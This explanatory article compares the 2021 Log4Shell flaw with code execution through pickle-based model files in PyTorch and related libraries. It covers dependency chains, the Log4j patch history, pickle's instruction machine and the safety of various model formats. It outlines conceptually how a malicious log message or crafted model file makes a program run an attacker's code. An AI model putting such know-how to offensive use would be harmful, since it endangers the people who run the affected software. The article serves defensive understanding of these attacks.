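# Log4j and machine-learning model files: do model-loading libraries need minimal mechanism and safe defaults?

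## What are dependency chains, model files and the two design principles?

A model-loading library opens a file holding a trained machine-learning model and rebuilds the model inside a running program. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, includes such a loader, and many packages built on PyTorch call it. Several common loaders share a weakness with Log4j, a package that Java programs use to log their activity. In December 2021 the software industry learned that text sent to a program could make Log4j fetch and run an attacker's code, through a feature that was on by default in many versions. Opening a model file can also run code chosen by whoever made the file, especially when the file uses pickle, Python's built-in storage format. A pickle file contains instructions that the loader carries out.

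Two principles from a 1975 paper on computer security apply to both Log4j and model-loading libraries. Economy of mechanism means keeping a design as small and simple as possible. Fail-safe defaults means denying anything that hasn't been explicitly permitted. Programs often include a model loader that their authors didn't choose, so it helps to know how it got there before weighing these principles for loaders.

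### Dependencies and version requirements

Programmers write only part of the code that their programs run. For the rest, they name packages that other people have published, and an installer downloads them. The packages that a program names are its direct dependencies. The installer also downloads the packages that those dependencies need, and any that those packages need in turn. These are the program's transitive dependencies.

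Suppose a developer is building a page that searches help articles by meaning. She installs one package, sentence-transformers, which turns sentences into lists of numbers that a program can compare. *sentence-transformers 6.3.0* (Reimers and Aarsen, 2026) lists nine requirements. One is torch, the package name for PyTorch. Another is transformers, a library of model designs from Hugging Face, a company that also runs a model hub, a public site where anyone can download model files. *transformers 5.9.0* (Hugging Face, 2026) also lists nine requirements, four of which are already on the first list. One of the five new ones is safetensors, which reads and writes a file format for models. The dependency chain therefore runs from the search page to sentence-transformers to transformers to safetensors. Installing sentence-transformers brings in fifteen packages, including itself, before counting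 whatever torch and the others require.

Maven, a tool that builds Java programs and fetches their packages, follows such chains through any number of levels, according to Apache Maven's *Introduction to the Dependency Mechanism*. In *After the Advisory* (2022), Ringland and Wetter measured how far vulnerabilities spread through dependencies in the packaging systems that Google's Open Source Insights project covers. Security advisories named a little over 200,000 package versions as vulnerable, 0.4% of the total. Almost 15 million others, 33%, depended directly or indirectly on a vulnerable package. The larger number overstates the danger, since a package may never call the faulty part of a vulnerable dependency, but it is a better guide to how many maintainers might have to act.

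A repair has to travel up the same chain. When maintainers at the bottom publish a fixed version, what happens next depends on the version requirements above it, that is, on which versions each package accepts. Python's standard installer, pip, chooses the latest version that satisfies all the constraints. For three of the packages in the example, the constraints work out as follows:

| Package | sentence-transformers 6.3.0 accepts | transformers 5.9.0 accepts | What pip can choose from |
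| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| safetensors | (does not name it) | 0.4.3 or later | 0.4.3 or later |
| tokenizers | 0.19 or later | 0.22.0 to 0.23.0 | 0.22.0 to 0.23.0 |
| huggingface-hub | 1.3.0 up to, but not including, 3.0.0 | 1.5.0 up to, but not including, 2.0 | 1.5.0 up to, but not including, 2.0 |

If the maintainers of safetensors fix a flaw in a new release, the next person to install sentence-transformers on a clean machine gets the fix without any change to the packages in between. A fix to tokenizers, which splits text into the units that a model reads, would not reach that person if it came in a version above 0.23.0. Hugging Face would first have to publish a transformers release that allows higher versions of tokenizers.

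The clean machine matters in that example because, according to pip's *upgrade options*, the installer considers only the copy already present unless the user asks for an upgrade. With the "only-if-needed" strategy, even upgrading sentence-transformers leaves its dependencies alone as long as the installed versions still meet its requirements. Teams that want repeatable installs run `pip freeze`, a command in pip's *user guide* that lists the exact version of every installed package. Installing from that list a year later reproduces the same versions, including any flaws they had.

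Most Java projects behave rather like the frozen list. Ringland and Wetter found that more than 99% of the requirements in Maven Central, the main public store of Java packages, name a single version, which Maven almost always installs. A fix therefore reaches a program only after the maintainers at each level publish a release that requires it, unless the program's developer overrides the version. She can do this by naming the fixed version directly in her own project, because Maven resolves conflicts by using the version named nearest to the program. If the packages in between cannot work with that version, she can wait for their maintainers to update them or remove the dependency that brought in the flaw, which may mean rewriting much of her own code.

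Open requirements spread bad releases as fast as good ones. In npm, the package manager for JavaScript, about three quarters of requirements accept new compatible versions automatically. In January 2022, the developer of colors, a popular npm package, deliberately published broken versions of it. More than 100,000 packages depended on colors in their latest release, and about half of them ended up with a broken version. npm's operators removed those versions in under 72 hours. Before they did, maintainers of little more than 1% of the affected packages had published corrected releases, and because those also spread automatically, they repaired 43% of the affected packages. Ringland and Wetter call neither convention superior, but they think npm's habits would have helped a good deal with a flaw like Log4j's, which was in old and widely used versions.

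### What a model file holds

Training a model means adjusting a large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well enough. Libraries keep the weights in tensors, which are arrays with any number of dimensions. *Saving and Loading Models* (Inkawhich, 2018), an official PyTorch tutorial, prints out the contents of a small image classifier, which are ten named tensors holding 62,006 numbers in total. `conv1.weight` has the shape 6 × 3 × 5 × 5, so it holds 450 numbers. The largest, `fc1.weight`, is 120 × 400 and holds 48,000.

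PyTorch calls this collection a state dict. It is a Python dictionary that maps each layer's name to its tensors. It also includes buffers, which are numbers that a model keeps without learning them directly, such as running averages. A state dict does not record how the layers fit together, and it omits the classifier's pooling step, which has no weights. To use a state dict, a program must already have the class, the code that defines the model's structure. The program creates an untrained model from that class, reads the dictionary from disk with `torch.load`, and copies the numbers into the model with `load_state_dict`.

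The alternative is to save the whole model object, which takes less code. Inkawhich explains that pickle stores a path to the file that defines the class, not the class itself, and uses that path at load time, so the saved model can stop working when someone moves or renames the code. The loader must also find code named in the model file. PyTorch has a restricted loading mode, `weights_only`, that lets a file use only the functions and classes on an approved list. Inkawhich's recipe for state dicts leaves that mode on, but the recipe for whole models switches it off.

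PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* recommends state dicts for compatibility and does not give security as a reason. The recommendation is not a safeguard, because a state dict saved in the usual way is still a pickle file. `torch.save` writes a zip archive in which one entry, `data.pkl`, is a pickled description of the object, and separate entries hold the raw numbers. By convention, files holding state dicts and files holding whole models both end in `.pt` or `.pth`, so a person who downloads one cannot tell from the name which it holds. More importantly, whoever saves the file chooses what to put in it, and that choice does not limit what a loader will do with a file that somebody built differently.

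Checkpoints are files saved during training, and they hold more than the model's weights. Resuming training also requires the state of the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights), and usually the number of passes completed through the training data and the latest error measurement. Inkawhich says such files are two to three times the size of the model alone. In everyday use, people now call almost any saved model a "checkpoint".

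People open model files made by strangers because training is expensive and somebody else has often done it already. Hugging Face gives sharing models "instead of training from scratch" as a reason to use its library, and counts more than a million checkpoints on its hub. Reimers and Aarsen point their users to over 15,000 ready-made models for sentence comparison alone. Even a model that only partly fits the job is useful, since a developer can copy the layers that match and train from there.

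Loading one of these models usually takes a single line of code. In Flair, a language-processing library from Humboldt University of Berlin that builds directly on PyTorch, `Classifier.load('ner')` loads a trained model that picks out names of people and places ("ner" is short for named entity recognition). The user chooses the task, and Flair's code determines which file to open and how to open it. A call site is the place where a program calls a function and sets its options. Here, the call site that opens the model file is inside Flair, where most users will never look.

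### Saltzer and Schroeder's principles

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for systems in which many people share one computer but should not all have the same powers. In one of their examples, an airline booking system, a reservation agent may book and cancel seats for people whose names he can supply, and a boarding agent may also print the passenger list. Smith (2012) traces the eight principles to five that Saltzer had drawn the year before from experience with Multics, an early multi-user system.

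Saltzer and Schroeder offered design principles because nobody had a complete method for building secure systems. A secure system has to prevent all unauthorised use, and a designer could prove that it does only by anticipating every possible threat. Penetration exercises had covered a large number of general-purpose systems, and in every one users could get unauthorised access to information.

Economy of mechanism is the instruction to "keep the design as simple and small as possible." Saltzer and Schroeder consider this good advice for any part of a system, but they give a particular reason to follow it in protection mechanisms, the parts that control which programs can reach which information. People notice an error in a sorting routine because the list comes out in the wrong order, but they don't notice an error that opens an unintended way in, because their normal work doesn't involve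 trying to get into places where they don't belong. Finding such an error requires inspecting the software line by line, which only works if the design is small.

Fail-safe defaults means "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion," an idea that Saltzer and Schroeder credit to E. Glaser in 1965. The system refuses access unless it finds a condition that permits it. In current terms, the designer should use an allowlist of what is permitted rather than a denylist of what is forbidden. One reason they give is that some objects in a large system will be "inadequately considered." If a program has 500 functions and its designers have thought properly about 480, an allowlist based on that review blocks the other 20, while a denylist leaves them available to anyone.

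Mistakes are easier to notice with an allowlist than with a denylist. If the designers leave a harmless function off an allowlist, someone with a legitimate need for it is refused and complains, so the mistake is found quickly. Leaving a dangerous function off a denylist breaks nothing, and the first person to notice may be an attacker. Saltzer and Schroeder apply the principle of safe defaults to a mechanism's internal workings as well as to what users see.

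Four of the other principles matter for model loading too. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. Least privilege means that every program and every user works with the smallest set of powers that the job requires. Least common mechanism means keeping to a minimum the machinery that many users share and depend on, since a mistake in it can harm all of them. Psychological acceptability means making protection easy enough to use that people apply it correctly as a matter of routine. (The remaining two are open design, which rules out relying on secrecy of the design, and separation of privilege, which asks for two keys where one would do.)

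These principles are not absolute rules. Saltzer and Schroeder write that they "serve best as warnings", meaning that a violation is a symptom of possible trouble, and a designer should check that the trouble is accounted for or unimportant. A loader that breaks one of them has not necessarily failed, but the violation needs an explanation.

Smith counts fail-safe defaults among the principles that still thrive, often under the name "deny by default". He says commercial and free software alike have left economy of mechanism, the other main principle, "far behind", because both depend on releasing improvements and each improvement adds complexity. He bases these judgements on textbooks, teaching standards and general practice rather than measurements, but few security engineers would dispute that software has been growing.

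### What the principles ask of a file loader

In the 1975 sense of access control, a user's program requests stored information and the system decides whether to provide it. A person who loads a model is entitled to use her own machine, and the loader normally runs with her authority. The requests that need checking come from the maker of the file, who is not present. The 1975 sense therefore fits model loading only loosely, although Smith observes that the original wording of fail-safe defaults covers safety and control systems as well as access control.

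Economy of mechanism therefore depends on what a file can make the loader do. An auditor has little to read if the loader can only copy numbers into arrays. But if it can import any installed package and call its functions, the auditor has much more to read, even when the loader's own code is short, because the mechanism includes every function a file could name. The dependency chain determines how many functions that is. On the machine of the developer with the search page, it includes the functions in all fifteen packages and in their dependencies.

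Whether a loader has fail-safe defaults depends on what it does when the caller leaves an option unset. Saltzer and Schroeder used "default" slightly differently, to mean the treatment of a case that no rule covers. A loader can be safe in one sense but not the other, for instance if it has a strict allowlist that is off until somebody asks for it, or a denylist that is always on. PyTorch's loader now does reasonably well in both senses. Since version 2.6, `torch.load` has used its restricted mode unless the caller opts out, and in that mode it refuses any function or class that is not on the allowlist.

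A loader's default matters more the further down the dependency chain the loader sits. A programmer who calls `torch.load` herself can read the manual and set the option either way. The Flair user who typed "ner" never sees the call, so she gets whatever setting Flair's developers wrote there or, if they left the option out, PyTorch's default.

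## What went wrong with Log4j, and why was it slow to fix?

Log4j keeps a log of events such as sign-ins and failed requests. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit, and thousands of other packages include it. The flaw that became public in December 2021, known as Log4Shell, came from a feature that the Log4j team had added on purpose.

### How a logged message could run code

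Log4j 2 can replace placeholders with real values, a feature called lookups. An administrator who wants the user's login ID on every line of the log puts a placeholder for it in Log4j's configuration, and Log4j fills in the ID as it writes. Placeholders in the configuration are harmless, but Log4j also searched for them in the messages being logged, which often contain text that strangers have typed.

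One kind of placeholder used the Java Naming and Directory Interface (JNDI), a standard part of Java through which a program asks for an object by name. The object may be on another machine, such as a directory server that the program reaches over the Lightweight Directory Access Protocol (LDAP). Goers (2021), in *CVE-2021-44228*, the email that announced the flaw for Apache, describes what this allowed. In plain steps:

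1. A stranger sends a program some text, perhaps in a form field. The text includes a JNDI placeholder naming a server that the stranger controls.
2. The program logs the text, as programs routinely do.
3. Log4j finds the placeholder and asks JNDI to fetch the named object from that server.
4. The program loads code from the server and runs it, with whatever powers the program has.

In the Log4j attack, as with a pickle file, input that looked like data contained instructions. The attacker needed no account on the system and nobody had to click on anything, so analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0.

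According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), a member of the open-source community requested JNDI lookups on 17 July 2013, to make it easier to store and retrieve data, and supplied the code. The Log4j team reviewed the code and accepted it the next day. The feature stayed in the library for eight years before anyone reported the danger.

Log4j's design conflicted with two of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, minimal mechanism and safe defaults. A logger's job is to record text, and contacting other machines because of something in that text is a large addition. The feature was also on by default, so developers who had never heard of JNDI could be running it. Versions after 2.10 included a setting that turned off placeholders in messages, but operators had to know about it to use it.

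Comparing Log4j 2 with the older Log4j 1 gives a rough idea of how much risk the extra mechanism added. Log4j 1 has a simpler design with no lookups, so it avoided the worst flaw. Apache considers its risk lower because a Log4j 1 program is open to a related attack only if its own configuration uses JNDI. Log4j 1 still isn't a safe choice, since Apache stopped supporting it in 2015.

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that a focused review in 2013 by someone who understood JNDI's security implications could have found the problem, but the volunteers running the project had no resources for one. Apache's developers told the Board that automated security testing would have missed the flaw, though an extensive code audit might have caught it. Saltzer and Schroeder made a similar point in 1975 about errors that ordinary use never reveals. Log4j's logs looked right in daily use, so only someone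 reading the code with an attacker in mind was likely to notice the flaw.

### From a private report to four releases

On 24 November 2021, Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud, emailed Apache a description of the problem and a working demonstration. Apache decided it couldn't keep the matter secret while everyone prepared, because too many organisations used Log4j. Its developers began reviewing a fix on 29 November, in public, as open-source projects usually do. They added the fix to the source code on 5 December and marked a candidate release the next day, without publishing a security advisory.

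On 9 December the Alibaba engineer warned Apache that people were discussing the flaw on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service. BoundaryX, a Chinese security company, had posted a partly blanked-out picture of an attack. Its post analysed the candidate release, so the Cyber Safety Review Board thought it reasonable to suppose that BoundaryX, or someone connected with it, had found the flaw by studying the fix, but could not confirm this. Reports of attacks soon spread on Twitter, and Apache released version 2.15.0 on 10 December, earlier than planned.

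There is little evidence that anyone used the flaw before it was disclosed. One technology company saw activity over two days from 1 December, and thought this was consistent with someone testing the engineer's own demonstration. The Board reviewed classified and unclassified government material and industry data and found no other use before 9 December. One company saw a spike in scanning less than two hours after the flaw was made public.

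Three more releases followed by 28 December, as researchers examined Log4j more closely. The current edition of the Apache Software Foundation's *Security* page lists the affected and fixed versions. The public entry for the flaw, *CVE-2021-44228* (2021), also records what happened to the feature: Apache turned off placeholders in messages by default in 2.15.0 and removed them completely in 2.16.0. (A CVE number is the public identifier of a disclosed vulnerability.)

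| Log4j release | Advisory date in 2021 | Main change | Principle applied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.15.0 | 10 December | Log4j ignores placeholders in messages by default, and JNDI can reach only LDAP servers on the same machine by default | Fail-safe defaults |
| 2.16.0 | 14 December | Code for placeholders in messages removed; JNDI off unless an operator turns it on | Economy of mechanism for the removal, fail-safe defaults for JNDI |
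| 2.17.0 | 18 December | LDAP support removed from JNDI, leaving one permitted protocol; endless loops in placeholders stopped | Mostly economy of mechanism |
| 2.17.1 | 28 December | JNDI names in database logging limited to the same protocol | Fail-safe defaults, through an allowlist |

Log4j 2.15.0 was an incomplete fix, and Apache had to follow it with 2.16.0. Version 2.15.0 stopped Log4j from acting on placeholders in messages by default, but it left the code for this in place, and user text could still reach that code by another route. Some administrators had configured Log4j to add a stored value, such as a login ID, to each log line. If an attacker controlled that value and put a JNDI placeholder in it, Log4j still acted on it. The Apache Software Foundation's *Apache Log4j CVEs* first described this second flaw as a way to make a program stop working. Researchers then showed that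 attackers could also use it to run code on several operating systems, and Apache now scores it 9.0, or critical.

A safer default covered the most common attack route but left a critical hole for four days, until Apache removed more of the mechanism. The Register reported the change in *Apache takes off, nukes insecure feature at the heart of Log4j* (2021). In a release note quoted by ONAP, an open-source networking project, the Log4j team wrote that it felt "having JNDI enabled by default introduces an undue risk for our users." Operators who needed JNDI could still turn it on with a setting.

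Log4j 2.17.0 still allowed placeholders in its configuration, but among other problems it fixed one in which a value that referred to itself made Log4j loop until the program crashed. Apache Software Foundation's *Apache Log4j Security Vulnerabilities* also records that, from this version, JNDI could no longer use LDAP at all. The flaw behind 2.17.1 was narrower, since an attacker already had to be able to change the logging configuration. Apache's current page lists 2.17.0 as the version that fixed this flaw, while the Cyber Safety Review Board lists 2.17.1, so the later version is the safer choice.

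Apache's security page now sorts everything that reaches a logger by who controls it, a distinction the old design ignored. Operators control the configuration and developers control the fixed parts of a log statement, so Log4j may act on both. Users control the content, and the page lists text that imitates Log4j's placeholders among the inputs to expect from an attacker. Under this rule, the 2013 feature would be a fault even if it had been off by default, because it let content trigger actions that only configuration should trigger.

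### How far the flaw had spread

A week after disclosure, Google's Open Source Insights team published a survey of the dependencies of every version of every package in Maven Central. The team counted a package as affected if at least one of its versions depended, directly or through other packages, on the faulty Log4j code. They counted it as fixed once it had a newer stable release that used Log4j 2.16.0 or no longer used Log4j.

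By 16 December the team had counted 35,863 affected packages, over 8% of all Maven packages. The average Maven security advisory affects 2% of packages, and the median less than 0.1%. About 7,000 of the affected packages depended on Log4j directly. For more than 80%, the flaw was more than one level down the dependency chain. For a majority it was five levels down, and for a few it was nine.

Google later corrected its headline count of affected packages. The original advisory had listed two components: log4j-api, the interface that a program's code calls, and log4j-core, which does the logging. Only log4j-core had the flaw. Counting that component alone, Google found over 17,000 affected packages on 19 December, about 4% of Maven Central. Ringland and Wetter, members of the Google team, later wrote that around 4,000 of these were direct dependents. Google did not publish corrected depth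 figures, so the "five levels" finding applies to the original, larger count. The proportions at each depth probably didn't change much, as direct dependents were about a fifth of the first group and a little under a quarter of the second.

The correction also affects the figures for repairs. Google reported that maintainers had fixed 4,620 packages in less than a week, around 13% of 35,863. Three days later it gave 25%, but 25% of the smaller total of a little over 17,000 is only about 4,300 packages. The apparent doubling may owe more to the smaller total than to new releases. Ringland and Wetter present the two percentages as successive points on a curve that, more than six months after disclosure, reached about 40%. That is roughly 7,000 packages, so repairs continued after the first fortnight, but much more slowly.

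These numbers cover only published packages and are an imperfect guide to danger. They leave out companies' private programs and software that vendors distribute directly, which don't appear in Maven Central. They also include some abandoned projects that nobody runs. Even so, fixing 40% in half a year was respectable. When Google looked at earlier critical advisories for Maven packages, maintainers had fixed only 48% of the affected packages, counting every fix no matter how long it took.

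### Why each level had to release in turn

In an invented example, a program called `shop` uses a package called `orders`, which uses `reports`, which uses `charts`, which uses `files`, which uses log4j-core, five levels below the program. Each package follows the usual Java practice of naming one exact version of the package beneath it, and `files` names log4j-core 2.14.1, which is vulnerable. The table shows what has to happen before `shop` gets the fixed version.

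| New release | Version it names of the package below | log4j-core version that `shop` gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| log4j-core 2.17.1 | none | 2.14.1 |
| `files` 3.2 | log4j-core 2.17.1 | 2.14.1 |
| `charts` 5.1 | `files` 3.2 | 2.14.1 |
| `reports` 2.1 | `charts` 5.1 | 2.14.1 |
| `orders` 7.4 | `reports` 2.1 | 2.14.1 |
| `shop`, rebuilt | `orders` 7.4 | 2.17.1 |

`shop` gets no fix until the last row. After Apache publishes its release, four groups of maintainers, who may never have heard of one another, must publish theirs in order. The maintainers of `charts` cannot name `files` 3.2 before it exists. If they publish a release the day before, it still names the old `files`, and they must publish again. If each step after Apache's release takes two weeks, `shop` waits ten weeks.

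A fix can be slow even when every group intends to publish it quickly. Suppose each of the four groups has a 90% chance of publishing within a month of being able to, independently of the rest. The chance that all four do so is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. One abandoned package in the middle of the chain stops the fix unless someone further up replaces that package or works around it.

With open requirements like those common in npm, the next clean build of `shop` would have picked up log4j-core 2.17.1 without new releases of the packages in between. In Java, the developer of `shop` can get the same result by overriding the version herself, but she has to know that `shop` depends on log4j-core. Google blamed slow patching partly on people's inability to see their indirect dependencies. Ringland and Wetter add that many developers rely on their tools' defaults. Real dependency graphs are also more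 complicated than this chain, and one package may reach Log4j by many paths.

Apache released four successive versions in 18 days, which added to the delay. Maintainers who moved promptly to 2.15.0 had to publish again for 2.16.0, and careful ones did so again for 2.17.0 and 2.17.1. Vendors further downstream were later still. Elastic's *Apache Log4j2 Remote Code Execution (RCE) Vulnerability* (2021), a notice the company kept updating, records that versions of its search engine Elasticsearch with Log4j 2.17.1 came out on 13 January 2022. Elastic's security team had worked on the problem throughout, yet this was 16 days after the Log4j release and five weeks after the flaw became public, and customers still had to install the update.

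Engineers who couldn't upgrade Log4j blocked outgoing network traffic or took machines offline, and some deleted the single file in the library that performed JNDI lookups. Deleting the file applied economy of mechanism by hand to someone else's software. This was quick, but each team first had to find every copy of Log4j, and nobody, including Apache, had a list of the products containing it.

### What attackers did

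Log4j was the first case for the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government had recently created to examine major computer security incidents. The board gathered evidence from nearly 80 organisations and individuals over 90 days. In July 2022 it reported that exploitation had so far been lower than many experts had predicted, which somewhat surprised it. It knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j.

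Five days after disclosure, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 exploit attempts a second. But security researchers were also scanning the internet for vulnerable machines, and from outside, their probes look much like attacks. Observers disagreed about how much of the activity was malicious. Akamai, another internet company, attributed about 57% of the first week's activity to known malicious actors, while a security firm told the Board that a high volume of early attempts came from security vendors and researchers.

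Successful break-ins are harder to count, since the Board found no authoritative source on them. Many organisations collected no data specific to Log4j, and reporting was mostly voluntary, so the Board's finding of low exploitation rests partly on a lack of reports. But one security company investigated several ransomware incidents between January and March 2022 in which the attackers had used the flaw. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also listed Log4j among the most routinely exploited vulnerabilities of 2021, based on exploitation in December alone.

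Defending against the Log4j vulnerability took a lot of work, regardless of how much attackers exploited it. One US cabinet department reported spending 33,000 hours protecting its own networks, about a year's work for sixteen people. The Board heard that such efforts delayed other work, including the response to other vulnerabilities. These efforts may be why exploitation stayed low, but the Board had no way to test that.

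### Five years of vulnerable downloads

The Cyber Safety Review Board called the Log4j flaw endemic and expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for "perhaps a decade or longer". *Log4Shell and Endemic Vulnerabilities in Open Source Libraries* (2022), from the non-profit MITRE, defines an endemic vulnerability as one that persists in software around the world long after it is discovered and fixed. MITRE thinks open-source libraries are especially prone to this because the products that contain them are harder to identify and patch. New products can include the flaw months or years after a safe version exists.

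Download figures so far support the prediction. Sonatype, the company that operates Maven Central, found that 40% of Log4j downloads in 2022 were of vulnerable versions. By late 2024 the share was 13%, according to SC Media's *Vulnerable instances of Log4j still being used nearly 3 years later*. Sonatype's *Unnecessary Risk* (2025) reports that it was still about 13% in 2025, or roughly 40 million of nearly 300 million downloads.

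In Sonatype's latest count, 2.49 million of almost 24.3 million log4j-core downloads (10.3%) were vulnerable, compared with nearly 12% for 2026 as a whole (Woollacott, *One-in-ten log4j-core downloads are still vulnerable*, December 2026).

Download counts don't measure how many vulnerable copies are installed. Automated systems may download the same old version every time they rebuild a program, and a vulnerable copy that has been running untouched since 2021 generates no downloads. Sonatype also sells tools for managing dependencies, so it has a commercial interest in the problem looking large. The trend is still informative because the company has been counting downloads from the same store.

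Sonatype gives two reasons why projects still download vulnerable versions of Log4j. Developers choose a version once and copy the build file from project to project, or Log4j arrives through another package and no team considers it their responsibility. In 2025, 29% of Log4j downloads in India and 28% in China were vulnerable, compared with 9% in the United States and 8% in France.

Log4j's fix has been widely adopted by the standards of Java packages. The maintainers of jdom2, a library for handling XML documents, also fixed a flaw in 2021 that lets an attacker crash a program, but almost 58% of jdom2 downloads in 2025 were still of the vulnerable version. Vulnerable versions may stay in use far longer when the flaw gets less publicity than Log4j's did.

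Attackers can still get in through old copies of Log4j. *Пятилетняя дыра открыла хакеру доступ к серверам с 6,8 миллиона документов* (Antipov, 2026), an October report on a Russian security news site, described an intruder who had used the five-year-old vulnerability to reach servers holding 6.8 million documents. The intruder knew how the database was organised and had checked what was in it, though investigators had not yet found signs of mass copying.

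## Why can opening a model file run code?

Log4j should have treated log messages as plain text, but a pickle file consists of instructions by design. Python's developers created the format so that a program could save almost any object and restore it later, and machine-learning libraries adopted it for models.

### The pickle machine

Python loads a pickle file with an interpreter that carries out the file's instructions in order until it reaches one that means "stop". The interpreter keeps unfinished work on a stack, a pile it adds to and removes from only at the top. Some instructions put a number or a piece of text on the stack, and others gather the top items into a list or a dictionary. Others import a Python function or class by name, or call it with arguments taken from the stack. Whatever is on top at the end is the loaded object. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) call this interpreter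 the Pickle Machine in *PICKLEBALL*, a paper about loading such files more safely.

Pickle must import a class to load an object that belongs to it, because the file stores the class's name but not its code. Numbers, text and lists need no imports. According to the Python documentation's *pickle* page, most classes need no extra code from the programmer. Pickle saves the object's attributes along with the class's name, and on loading it creates an empty object of that class and fills in the attributes.

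That procedure doesn't suit every object. Kellas and colleagues give the example of a tensor whose numbers are in a separate file, so a function has to read that file to rebuild the tensor. For such cases, a class can define a method named `__reduce__`, which returns a function and its arguments. Pickle writes both into the model file, and the loader calls the function.

Suppose a developer has a `Vocabulary` object, which holds a list of words and an index of their positions. Her program can work out the index from the list, so she saves only the list. The class is in a file called `labels.py`:

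```python
class Vocabulary:
    def __init__(self, words):
        self.words = words
        self.position = {w: i for i, w in enumerate(words)}

    def __reduce__(self):
        return (Vocabulary, (self.words,))
```

She saves a vocabulary of two words, "cat" and "dog". When she loads it again, the machine goes through the steps below. (The real file also contains some housekeeping, such as a version number.)

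| Instruction | Stack afterwards, top on the right |
| --- | --- |
| Put two pieces of text on the stack | "labels", "Vocabulary" |
| `STACK_GLOBAL`: remove both, import the class they name, put it on the stack | the class `Vocabulary` |
| `EMPTY_LIST`, then `APPENDS`: make a list and add the two words | the class, ["cat", "dog"] |
| `TUPLE1`: wrap the list up as a single argument | the class, (["cat", "dog"],) |
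| `REDUCE`: remove both, make the call, put the result on the stack | a new `Vocabulary` object |
| `STOP`: hand over the top item | |

The index is back, because calling the class ran the code that builds it.

The `__reduce__` method ran only when the developer saved the file. The loader gets a name and some arguments, and it can't tell whether a `__reduce__` method produced them. Someone else could write a file that names a different function in place of `Vocabulary`, and the loader would import and call that function. Python comes with functions that run operating-system commands or run text as a program, so a malicious file needs only the name of one of these functions and some text to pass to it.

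*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risky instructions into those that import, invoke or alter objects. The last group is easy to overlook because adding an entry to a dictionary is harmless if the file built the dictionary. But a file can also import a dictionary that the running program relies on and change it.

All this happens before the loader returns anything, so inspecting the loaded model afterwards is too late, and the model may look normal anyway. In *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) tested 10,528 model files from Hugging Face by trying to add a harmless instruction that wrote one word to a text file. The test worked on 10,096 of them (96%). About 1,900 of those were in ONNX, a format without pickle's instructions, and the test worked on them only because the loading program read a text note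 from the file and ran it. Excluding the ONNX files and five TorchScript files, the test worked on 8,190 of 8,604 pickle-based files (95%). The failures were mainly due to missing libraries.

### What PyTorch writes

PyTorch has used the ZIP layout for `torch.save` by default since version 1.6.0, without compression. For the small image classifier with ten tensors and 62,006 numbers, at four bytes per number, the archive would look like this:

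| Entry | Contents |
| --- | --- |
| `data.pkl` | The pickled description: each tensor's name, shape and number type, and which entry holds its numbers |
| `byteorder` | The order in which the saving computer arranged the bytes of each number |
| `data/0` to `data/9` | The numbers themselves, 248,024 bytes in total |
| `version` | A version number for the loader |

Only `data.pkl` contains instructions. For each tensor there is a call to a PyTorch function that rebuilds it, with the shape and location as arguments. The bytes under `data/` go into memory as they are, and no pickle instruction interprets them. (Tensors on a few kinds of accelerator chip are an exception, because PyTorch pickles those as NumPy arrays, the standard Python format for tables of numbers.)

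The description also records where in an entry a tensor starts and how far apart its numbers are, since two tensors can share the same stored numbers. In an example from PyTorch's documentation, one tensor holds the numbers 1 to 9 and a second holds the even ones. The file stores the nine numbers once and records the second tensor as every other number, starting from the second. Sharing can also waste space, because saving a five-number slice of a 999-number tensor writes all 999 numbers unless the user copies the slice first.

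The description of a state dict consists of names, shapes, number types and positions, which JSON, a plain text format for structured data, could express just as well without a general-purpose machine. According to Python's documentation, loading untrusted JSON doesn't in itself let an attacker run code. PyTorch uses pickle because `torch.save` accepts nearly any Python object, including whole models and the state of an optimiser.

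### Formats between data and code

Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, ask whether a format stores data or code, and whether the file alone is enough to rebuild the model. The answers are related because a file that includes the model's structure has to express it as data or code. XGBoost, a library for models made of decision trees, can describe a whole model in JSON because all its models share one general design. Neural networks are harder to describe this way because researchers keep inventing new kinds of layer. A format for them can either offer a fixed set of operations or let the file include code.

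The table runs from the least expressive format to the most.

| Format | What a file can express |
| --- | --- |
| safetensors | Named arrays of numbers, with their types and shapes |
| GGUF, used mainly for running language models | Arrays plus a description of the model |
| ONNX, for moving models between frameworks | Arrays plus a graph of predefined operations |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | A complete TensorFlow program as a graph, including operations that read and write files |
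| TorchScript | The model's program in a restricted form of Python, which can run without Python installed |
| Keras files with Lambda layers | A list of layers, some of which contain compiled Python code |
| pickle | Calls to any function or class that the loader can import |

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) rated fifteen formats in *Models Are Codes* and knew of no way to inject code through the first three. Bugs in the programs that read these files are a separate risk. Casey and colleagues mark ONNX as unsafe because of the text-note experiment, but a program that runs untrusted notes as code is unsafe with any format that can hold a note.

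Researchers disagree about SavedModel. Nabeel and Starov (2026), in *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs*, call it inherently more secure than pickle because it doesn't directly support running arbitrary Python code. Digregorio and colleagues say that it allows arbitrary code execution by design, and Zhao and colleagues place it in between. Part of the disagreement is about when the harm happens. Opening a SavedModel file doesn't call Python functions specified in the file, but the graph's operations can access files and the network when somebody runs the model. This distinction may matter little to a user who opens a model in order to run it. As of 2025, Kellas and colleagues knew of no real-world attacks through SavedModel or ONNX.

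Keras, a library for building neural networks, lets developers put their own short functions between standard layers by using Lambda layers. Saving the model saves these functions as compiled Python. The recommended `.keras` file is a ZIP archive with a JSON description, so it looks like a data format, but it can contain code in a Lambda layer. Since version 2.13, Keras has blocked loading Lambda layers from `.keras` files unless the user turns off safe mode. The older HDF5 files can also contain Lambda layers.

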